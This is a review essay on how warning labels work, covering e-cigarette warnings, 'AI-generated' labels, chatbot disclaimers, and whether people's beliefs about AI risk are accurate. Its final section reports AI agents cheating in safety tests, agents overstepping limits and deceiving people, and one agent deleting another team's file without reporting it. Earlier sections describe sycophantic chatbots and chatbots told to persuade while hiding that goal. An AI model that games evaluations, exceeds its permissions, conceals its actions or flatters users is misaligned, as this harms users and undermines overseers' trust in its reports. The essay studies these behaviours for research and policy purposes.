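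Two events stand out among the possible causes. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration extended "The Real Cost", its campaign to keep young people from smoking, to e-cigarettes. In 2019 an outbreak of severe lung injuries affected thousands of people who vaped. Investigators linked it mainly to an additive in cannabis vapes, but many people probably heard only that vaping was destroying lungs. Gerber's team compared survey answers from before and after the two events and concluded that both probably worsened opinions of e-cigarettes. The events came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects from each other or from those of the news coverage.

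No one has shown that a label caused the change. American e-cigarette packages have had to carry a warning that nicotine is addictive since August 2018, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect. The warning doesn't compare e-cigarettes with cigarettes, and a person who sees warnings on both might conclude that they are about equally dangerous, much as shoppers do with carpets and candles that carry Proposition 65 warnings. This is only a hypothesis, and the campaign and the outbreak were far more conspicuous than the warning.

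*Impact of e-cigarette health warnings on motivation to vape and smoke*, by Brewer, Jeong and colleagues, tested whether e-cigarette warnings push people toward smoking. In August 2018, the researchers showed different warnings to 2,218 American adults who vaped, smoked or did both, while a control group saw a message about littering. The results gave more support to the rival possibility that the warnings discourage smoking as well as vaping. This is reassuring about short-term motivation, but it does not show which product the participants thought was worse.

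*Risk Perceptions of E-Cigarettes and the Evaluation of EVALI Messaging* (Jin, Kenkel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that official wording can change whether people rank e-cigarettes as more or less harmful than cigarettes. (EVALI is the official abbreviation for the lung injuries of 2019.) The researchers first surveyed adult smokers in Australia, China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all eight countries, many smokers wrongly thought e-cigarettes were more harmful than cigarettes, so American campaigns can't be the whole explanation. Smokers' beliefs about vaping were correlated with their beliefs about smoking and with what their own government had told them.

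Jin and colleagues then ran online experiments in which smokers read official messages about the outbreak. The British message, which explained that e-cigarettes carry a low risk relative to smoking, reduced false beliefs, while the American message increased them. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the difference cannot come from who tends to read each government's advice. The experiments show the effects soon after reading, and smokers outside a study may never see the message or may see it beside alarming headlines.

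The two governments also wrote for different readers. Adult smokers who don't vape will often smoke instead, so they need the information in the British comparison. But teenagers who do neither could take "less harmful than smoking" as permission to vape, when they would usually have used nothing. Cristina Thomas, the other leader of the UT Southwestern study, wants messages that discourage young people from using either product while giving adult smokers accurate information. Jin and colleagues' participants were smokers, so their results do not show whether the British wording would make vaping more attractive to people who have never smoked.

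## What AI-generated labels do to labeled and unlabeled content

A cancer warning is accurate on every brand of cigarette, but an "AI-generated" label describes only how an item was made, so it appears on true and false items alike. A newspaper might illustrate an accurate report with an AI image, while a hoaxer attaches a genuine photograph to a lie. Readers who treat the label as a judgment of truth will doubt the newspaper's report and may trust the hoaxer's unlabeled post. Most experiments suggest that readers make this mistake to some extent, though the effects are usually small.

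### Lower belief in labeled items

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. A "false" label had three times the effect, so participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". They rated the labeled headlines lower because they assumed that AI had written them with no human supervision.

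Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the labeling rule. The EU exempts reviewed text, so a labeled article there may well have had no human check. On a platform that labels any use of AI, the assumption would often be wrong. Readers do seem to care about the difference. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning training to rate research abstracts. These readers could not reliably tell which abstracts AI had written, but they preferred human-written abstracts edited by AI to those written by a human or AI alone.

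The best evidence on the general public comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Its 3,861 British participants came from a panel that recruits by random sampling of addresses, whereas most such experiments rely on volunteers. In mid-2024 they all read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a policy of paying every person a regular sum. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. These people rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were 0.10 points less interested in the policy on a four-point scale. The label did not measurably change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation in online news.

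Readers rated the labeled article lower but did not become more worried about online news as a whole, which is evidence against the idea that AI labels alarm the public. They saw only one label, however, and a feed full of them might have a different effect. Wang and colleagues also did not vary whether the article was accurate, so it is unclear whether the readers who doubted it were judging more or less accurately than the rest.

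Part of the doubt seems to come from unfamiliarity. The label lowered perceived accuracy much less among the half of participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI. The reported figures imply a fall of about 0.08 points for this group and 0.24 points for the others. If unfamiliarity is part of the cause, the label's effect should shrink as people get used to AI.

### Doubting the source but accepting the argument

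People can mistrust a source and still find its argument convincing. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and told the third nothing about the author.

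In the two groups told who wrote the messages, 92% of people believed what they were told. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference to that shift, to judgments of accuracy or to willingness to share. The results rule out a difference of more than about two points, or a fifth of the messages' effect, between the AI label and no label. Older people, however, were less persuaded by a message labeled as from "AI" than by the same message labeled as from a "human expert".

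The wording may have softened the label's effect, since participants read that the author was an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which is more flattering than anything the law requires. Results from other research are more mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for some of the loss. But a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarized in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators were equally able to change perceptions, attitudes and behavior. AI was weaker only at changing people's intentions.

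The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested were accurate, so readers had no reason to resist them, and the null result is not a failure of calibration. It is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that labels will protect the public from AI propaganda. The researchers did not run an experiment with false messages, which could show whether the label protects anyone.

### A Chinese experiment in which false posts gained

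Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, compared true and false content. In spring 2024, they had 433 people in China rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. Four posts were accurate, and four were based on rumors that experts had debunked. A random selection of the posts had a red label at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

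The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and, as the published coefficients appear to show, raised that of false posts by roughly 0.7 points. Readers could still tell the two apart, but the credibility gap shrank by about 0.9 points. The label clearly failed on ranking accuracy, meaning how much more people believe true items than false ones.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label helps false claims that look factual because it makes readers think of a machine as objective, but hurts careful explanations because it also makes them think of a machine as cold and unaccountable. They add that Chinese readers may be more optimistic about AI than Western ones, though they did not test this. Participants with more negative attitudes toward AI penalized true posts more heavily and, in one of the two topics, gave false posts less of a boost.

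The label may instead have made readers less sure of themselves. The researchers had chosen true posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certain readers would rate both kinds closer to the middle of the scale, producing the same pattern. The study used only eight posts, and Altay and Gilardi found that labeled false headlines lost credibility, so the gain for false posts needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

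### Less trust in people who disclose

Labels also affect the reputation of people who use AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) covers tasks ranging from communications to analytics and art, and people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors. Across 13 experiments, more than 5,000 participants placed less trust in people who admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

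Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though an admission that everyone has to make reveals nothing about a person's character. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, which gives people some reason to disclose it themselves. That reason is weaker when exposure is unlikely. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, people lose less trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half.

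*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a magazine-style creator on Instagram who had not disclosed their AI edits to images. The creator said they considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

### "AI-generated" against "misleading"

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process-based labels such as "AI-generated" with harm-based labels such as "misleading" in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading, then rated their belief in its claim after an unrelated task. If readers understood "AI-generated" as a statement about origin alone, the harm-based labels should lower belief much more.

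In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. To separate the effects of origin and harm more carefully, the second experiment had some people read that AI had generated the image, some that it could mislead people, and some both. The reported averages imply that the origin notice alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations and the harm notice alone by about 0.21. Together they lowered it by 0.34, less than the sum of the two.

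The labels did differ in how they affected people's stated willingness to share the post. "AI-Generated" barely changed it in either experiment, whereas the labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI reduced it. Perhaps people will share a picture they know is fake if it is funny. Participants also recognized that "AI-Generated" was more informative than the other labels about how the image was made. Even so, on average they rated every label as at least somewhat helpful in judging whether the post was true.

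Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar pattern among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw six AI images and six genuine news photographs, and rated whether the events shown had taken place. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the events shown in those images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. The smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so this comparison shows only that adding a warning to a disclosure of AI origin made no detectable difference.

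Both studies used labels on misleading images, where lower belief is an improvement. But laws such as China's also require the "AI-generated" label on harmless items. If readers react to that label about as strongly as to "misleading", these laws in effect put a mild warning on content that does not need one.

### What readers infer from a missing label

The **implied truth effect** is the gain in credibility of unlabeled items when other items carry a label. Pennycook and colleagues identified it in 2020 in experiments with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. In the first experiment, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings lowered belief in flagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unflagged ones by 0.011. Adding "verified" labels to some headlines counteracted the effect. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) report in *EEG and Eye-Tracking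 Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that explaining the labeling policy to participants did not remove it.

A missing label is some evidence that an image is not AI-generated. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 images in a feed come from AI and the platform labels a third of those, about 67. Of the 933 unlabeled images, 133 come from AI, or 14%. A reader who sees no label should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that an image is AI-generated from 20% to 14%, not to zero. A one-third labeling rate is realistic. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified carried a platform label. Even among test uploads that contained standard AI signals, only 61% received one.

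In the German experiment, exposure to labels raised belief in unlabeled images by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in labeled images by about five times as much, 0.091. Belief in genuine photographs rose by 0.024, which is an improvement. Belief in unlabeled AI images, where an increase would be harmful, rose by 0.011, which could be chance. The sample was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

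These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform must label to do more good than harm. If it labels a third of them, there are two unlabeled fakes for each labeled one. Belief falls by 0.091 for the labeled fake and rises by at most 0.038 for the other two combined, so labeling still reduces belief in fakes overall. Labeling does more harm than good only if the platform labels fewer than about one fake in six. This estimate assumes that the spillover stays the same size however many labels people see, which nobody has shown. It also ignores hoaxes that use real photographs, which an accurate AI label would not cover.

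Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, included those hoaxes. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 news-like posts, divided equally among true and false claims with AI and human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on every AI image, and a third saw the wrong status on a third of the posts, so that some real photographs carried the label and some AI images did not. In the two groups with labels, belief changed as follows compared with the group without them:

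| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI image (usually labeled) | Believed less often | Believed less often |
| Human-made image (usually unlabeled) | No clear change | Believed more often |

People were using the label as a shortcut to decide whether the claim was true. It helped with false claims illustrated by AI and hurt with two of the other three kinds of post, and on balance people became slightly worse at telling true from false. The researchers measured this ability with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

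d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into its position on a normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a barely statistically significant drop (p = 0.046). Because participants were skeptical of all claims, this is roughly equivalent to belief in true claims falling from 41% to 40% and belief in false claims rising from 24% to 25%.

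In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Koltermann (2026) quotes Höltervennhoff as saying that "people become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The data don't quite match this, because participants' overall tendency to reject claims did not differ significantly between the groups. Labels seem to have moved trust from labeled posts to unlabeled ones without lowering it overall.

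People who were shown some wrong labels still relied on the labels, even though 72% of them thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images, as did 67% of the people whose labels were all correct. Viewers have little to check a label against. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at faces and found that their responses varied with the label but were the same for AI-generated and real faces. Anyone who keeps a label off a convincing fake can therefore benefit from the trust that honest labeling creates.

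### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree partly because researchers asked different questions. Labels reduce belief that a pictured event took place more reliably than they reduce support for a policy. This is probably because readers can judge an argument on its merits, but must rely on a picture's source to know whether the event happened. Articles and headlines fall in between. The implied truth effect may also differ by medium, since Altay and Gilardi found none for unlabeled headlines.

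A label's effect also depends on the surrounding content. Mitrevska and colleagues describe research in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles and trusted the supposedly AI-written ones less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single post, whereas the German participants saw real and AI images side by side. This could explain why the same "AI-generated" label had a larger effect in Germany, but the German study also took place more than a year later and in another language, which could explain the difference too.

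Lin and Zhang's unusual result could be due to running the study in China, but it could also be due to their different topic, red label or use of the word "detected". Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no differences between their American and European participants that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. To isolate the effect of country, researchers would have to run the same experiment in China and in the West.

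The most important difference is in how often the labeled items were false, because it determines whether a drop in trust counts as a success:

| Experiment | AI-made items that were false or misleading | Effect of trusting all labeled items less |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | All | Beliefs become more accurate |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | All | Beliefs become more accurate |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Half, the same as for human-made items | Gains and losses roughly cancel |
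| Lin and Zhang | Half | Gains and losses roughly cancel |
| Gallegos and colleagues | None | Beliefs become less accurate |

A reader who trusted AI less would look discerning in the first two experiments and prejudiced in the last. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, a label gave no evidence of whether a claim was true, because AI and human-made images accompanied false claims equally often (a likelihood ratio of 1, in the Bayesian terms used for GM food). Participants could not have known this, and the researchers had told them that their task was to identify false claims, which may have encouraged them to treat the label as a clue.

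Real feeds probably fall between these designs. If 30% of posts with labeled AI images make false claims, compared with 10% of other posts, readers who trust the labeled posts somewhat less will rank posts more accurately. If the two rates are equal, trusting labeled posts less will not improve readers' rankings, and some true reports will lose credibility.

Labeled items could be more truthful than unlabeled ones. Publishers who obey disclosure laws are more likely to be honest than people who evade them, and hoaxers have good reason to strip out the marks that trigger a label. News organizations may also start to use more AI illustrations. A label that once mostly marked fakes would then mostly mark the work of people who follow the rules, and readers who had learned to distrust labeled content would be wrong increasingly often.

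## What warnings on chatbots change

People using a chatbot nearly always know they are talking to AI, whereas people scrolling through a feed may not know that AI made a picture. A notice therefore gives chatbot users new information only if it describes how the chatbot behaves. Such notices can change what people think of a chatbot without changing how much it persuades them, or the reverse.

### A warning about flattery

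Chatbots tend to agree with and validate their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair them, but trusted that chatbot more than a less flattering one.

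Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would help. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited adults online who recalled a dispute much like one of four ambiguous examples, such as excluding someone. The 2,610 people in the final sample each discussed their dispute, over eight messages, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified.

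One group saw no label, and three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated that warning and added that such behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two flattery warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The table shows the differences from the unlabeled group as Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. At d = −0.18, the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less than about 57% of the people who saw no label did.

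| Rating after the conversation | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

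Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed perceptions of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. The evidence on influence is less clear than their title suggests. They had decided beforehand to call a warning ineffective only if its interval ruled out a benefit of 0.15, the smallest effect they thought mattered, and only one of the four intervals in the table does so. People's belief that they were right fell nearly as much as their rating of the chatbot's objectivity (0.08 or 0.09, versus 0.11), although only the fall in objectivity was statistically significant. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on nearly everything the study measured, or no effect on influence.

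The experiment had no group with an impartial chatbot, so it can't show what share of the flattery's effect a warning removes. It also can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, because nobody knows which participants were in the right, and those participants had no reason to change their minds.

### Why people can distrust a chatbot and still follow it

One of three explanations Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that a label affects people's deliberate judgment of the chatbot, while flattery works on their feelings. Neither warning reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), an earlier set of studies by Ibrahim's team, users preferred flattering AI because it made them feel understood. Flattery from other people can also influence someone who knows it is insincere. Picture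 warnings on cigarettes changed what smokers did without changing how risky they thought smoking was, and these banners did the reverse. The pictures worked by upsetting people, which a line of text above a friendly conversation is unlikely to do.

Another explanation is that a general warning does not feel personal. People readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The last explanation is that a label makes people think they understand the chatbot and so rely on it more. If that effect were strong, people who saw the warnings should have felt more in the right than people who saw none, but if anything they felt slightly less so.

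The chatbot's omissions may also matter, because a warning can make users discount what a chatbot wrote but can't supply what it left out. The 2025 preprint of Cheng and colleagues' study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that the flattering chatbot was much less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

Users also have to guess how much to discount a chatbot's agreement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they were in the right, and that a chatbot would side with 80% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong. When it sides with them, Bayes' rule raises their estimate to 80%. If the warning makes them think it would side with half of the users who are wrong, the estimate rises only to 62%. But the chatbot in the experiment had instructions to side with everyone, which users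 could not tell from the word "may" in the banner. Its agreement was therefore worthless as evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model how a flattering chatbot can lead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly to become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. Their result comes from theory and simulation, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

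Warnings also seem to do little about the effects of flattery in political conversations. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence, based on three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warnings against this kind of overconfidence and found that they did not reduce it.

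### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings can work better against a chatbot that is trying to change people's minds, if they reveal its instructions. In late July 2026, just before the EU's duty to disclose chatbots took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design. It rose by only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

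The plain label probably failed because people already knew that they had talked to an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% knew this. Almost 30% of the unlabeled group remembered seeing a label. People who read the instructions, by contrast, argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

A general warning may be enough to make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, averaging the percentage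 reductions across topics. The unwarned groups moved 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced that by about 2 points, or roughly a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, though. Part of the 8.4 points may also not be persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle when people answer the same question twice.

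This warning reduced the chatbot's influence without detectably lowering trust in generative AI. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that a warning has to feel specific to work.

Warnings about persuasion work better than warnings about flattery, perhaps because people resist a chatbot that tries to change their minds more readily than one that takes their side. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the effect of their disclosure depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand. Nobody has tested both kinds of warning in the same experiment.

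Making chatbots less persuasive does not always make people's beliefs more accurate. Every chatbot in these experiments was set up to persuade, so some extra doubt was reasonable. If a law put the same general warning on every chatbot, people might also discount balanced answers, or accurate ones that would have led them to drop a conspiracy theory. A notice that quotes a chatbot's instructions to persuade avoids this problem, since chatbots without such instructions would not carry it. But it depends on the company's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

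### "AI can make mistakes"

The most familiar notice on chatbots warns of errors, and New York's A 3411 would require a similar one. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false answers from AI. They distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

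In a randomized trial with medical students, Kıyak and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how the students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source of information made them more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

A notice can also reduce reliance without improving people's judgment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 Americans to answer hard questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in photographed jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information".

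Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio of how often people followed good advice to how often they followed bad advice. If a notice cut the share who followed good advice from 60% to 45%, and the share who followed bad advice from 40% to 30%, people would rely on the chatbot less but would be no better at telling good advice from bad, because the ratio would still be 1.5. The reminder improved this ratio on the law school questions but not on the jars, where it made people give the advice less weight overall.

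About half of the advice on the law school questions was wrong. Where a chatbot is nearly always right, a notice that makes people ignore more of its advice would do them more harm.

Many people already know that chatbots can make mistakes, as the notice warns. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred reminders to check the results. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise against vague, repeated warnings. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which makes chatbots, and the survey measured which warnings people like, not whether the warnings work. People can dislike a warning that still works, as with picture warnings on cigarettes.

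One respondent said, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong," which a standard notice doesn't state. Others wanted to know how to check its answers. Making answers easier to check seems to help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 308 people in which links to sources led participants to follow wrong answers less and right answers more. Explanations from the AI led them to follow both wrong and right answers more.

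### Can a disclaimer reassure people?

A user might read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the chatbot more. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports that some participants did, including one who said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This is weak evidence because it comes from written comments in a survey of 52 mostly well-educated people, who read paragraphs of general information about AI and did not use a chatbot. The survey's ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one.

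Larger experiments give little support to the idea that these messages reassure users. The flattery warnings lowered trust, and the plain AI labels did not measurably raise it. Some users may still feel reassured, since these results are averages.

Warnings may falsely reassure parents and legislators more than users. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings could offer "a false sense of protection". A legislature that had required a banner might regard the problem as solved, and a survey showing that users now trusted chatbots less would seem to confirm this, even if chatbots still influenced them just as much.

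### Repeated reminders

The companion-chatbot laws that require regular notices rely mostly on the plainest message, that the user is talking to an AI. That message had no measurable effect in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Repeating it every three hours is unlikely to teach users much, and Bo and colleagues caution, as do Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, that habituation could weaken stronger notices too.

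But legislators mainly want the reminders to interrupt users' attachment, which these experiments did not test. The experiments involved adults in one short conversation, whereas legislators are concerned about children and people who return to a companion for hours at a time. A banner that stays on screen also does not interrupt anything. To test this, researchers would have to follow companion users for weeks and measure how long they spend with the chatbot and how much they depend on it.

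The flattery warnings made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, which may be the most relevant result for legislators worried about dependence. Fewer conversations would mean less influence, even if each one swayed people as much as before. But participants stated their intentions after a single chat, and nobody checked whether they returned.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose changing the chatbots themselves, for example by having them present several perspectives or ask questions before taking the user's side. New York's ban on flattery in chatbots that talk with children is closer to that approach than to a label.

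## What counts as an accurate belief about AI risk

The flattery experiment had no correct answer to compare people's beliefs with, and the wider argument over AI labels has a similar problem. We can't tell whether a label exaggerates a risk unless we know how large the risk is. Researchers have measured some AI failures well enough to give a figure. For others they have only a list of incidents, and for catastrophes they have only expert opinion, which varies enormously.

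### Failures with a measured rate

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of them cheat. They may tamper with the program that scores their work or cross a limit they were supposed to respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

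That example comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each one cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, did something similar with hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden "flag" without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates from 475 runs per model. This table shows some of the results:

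| Model | Developer | Tester | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Gray Swan | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Gray Swan | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Gray Swan | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Gray Swan | 62.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | UK AISI | 7.8% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | Anthropic | UK AISI | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | UK AISI | 11.4% |
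| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI | UK AISI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | UK AISI | 14.1% |

Putting the same notice, such as "AI agents may cheat", on all of Gray Swan's models would repeat the pooling problem of Proposition 65. A user who took it to mean that any agent cheats in 10% of runs would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and underestimate it by a factor of six for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

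These rates are the best benchmark available for any AI risk, but they are not the chance that an agent will cheat on a given user's task. The testers chose the scenarios, and everyday work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. UK AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating and calls its figures lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, has published similar figures and cautions that they reflect what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

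### Incidents without a total

The evidence on AI failures in ordinary use is mostly a count of reported incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub. An automated classifier rated 1,468 of the incidents as causing no real damage and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports.

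To turn the count into a rate, we would need to know how many agent sessions people ran. About one session in 280 went wrong if the reports came from a million sessions, or about one in 280,000 if they came from a billion. Either figure would also leave out every incident that no one noticed or posted about.

Expert collections have the same limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. METR chose the cases because they were interesting, so we can't use them to estimate how common such behavior is.

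Counts also depend on what companies disclose. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. If companies start to disclose more, counts will rise even if agents behave no worse.

An incident proves that a failure is possible, which is what the courts in the glyphosate case called a hazard. A person who believes that AI agents sometimes break into other people's systems is right, but a list of cases can't show how often they do.

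### Expert estimates of catastrophe

No one can measure how often AI causes human extinction, because it could happen only once. The closest thing to a benchmark is a survey of experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. When asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

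The mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. This gap makes it hard to call a member of the public's estimate wrong. An answer of 10%, for example, is twice the median but below the mean. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had not seen the agents that Gray Swan and UK AISI tested.

Opinions outside the survey span nearly the whole scale. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI researchers may not be neutral judges. Kestin and Soares suggest that understanding the technical difficulties could raise researchers' estimates, while career choice could lower them, since people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid building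 it.

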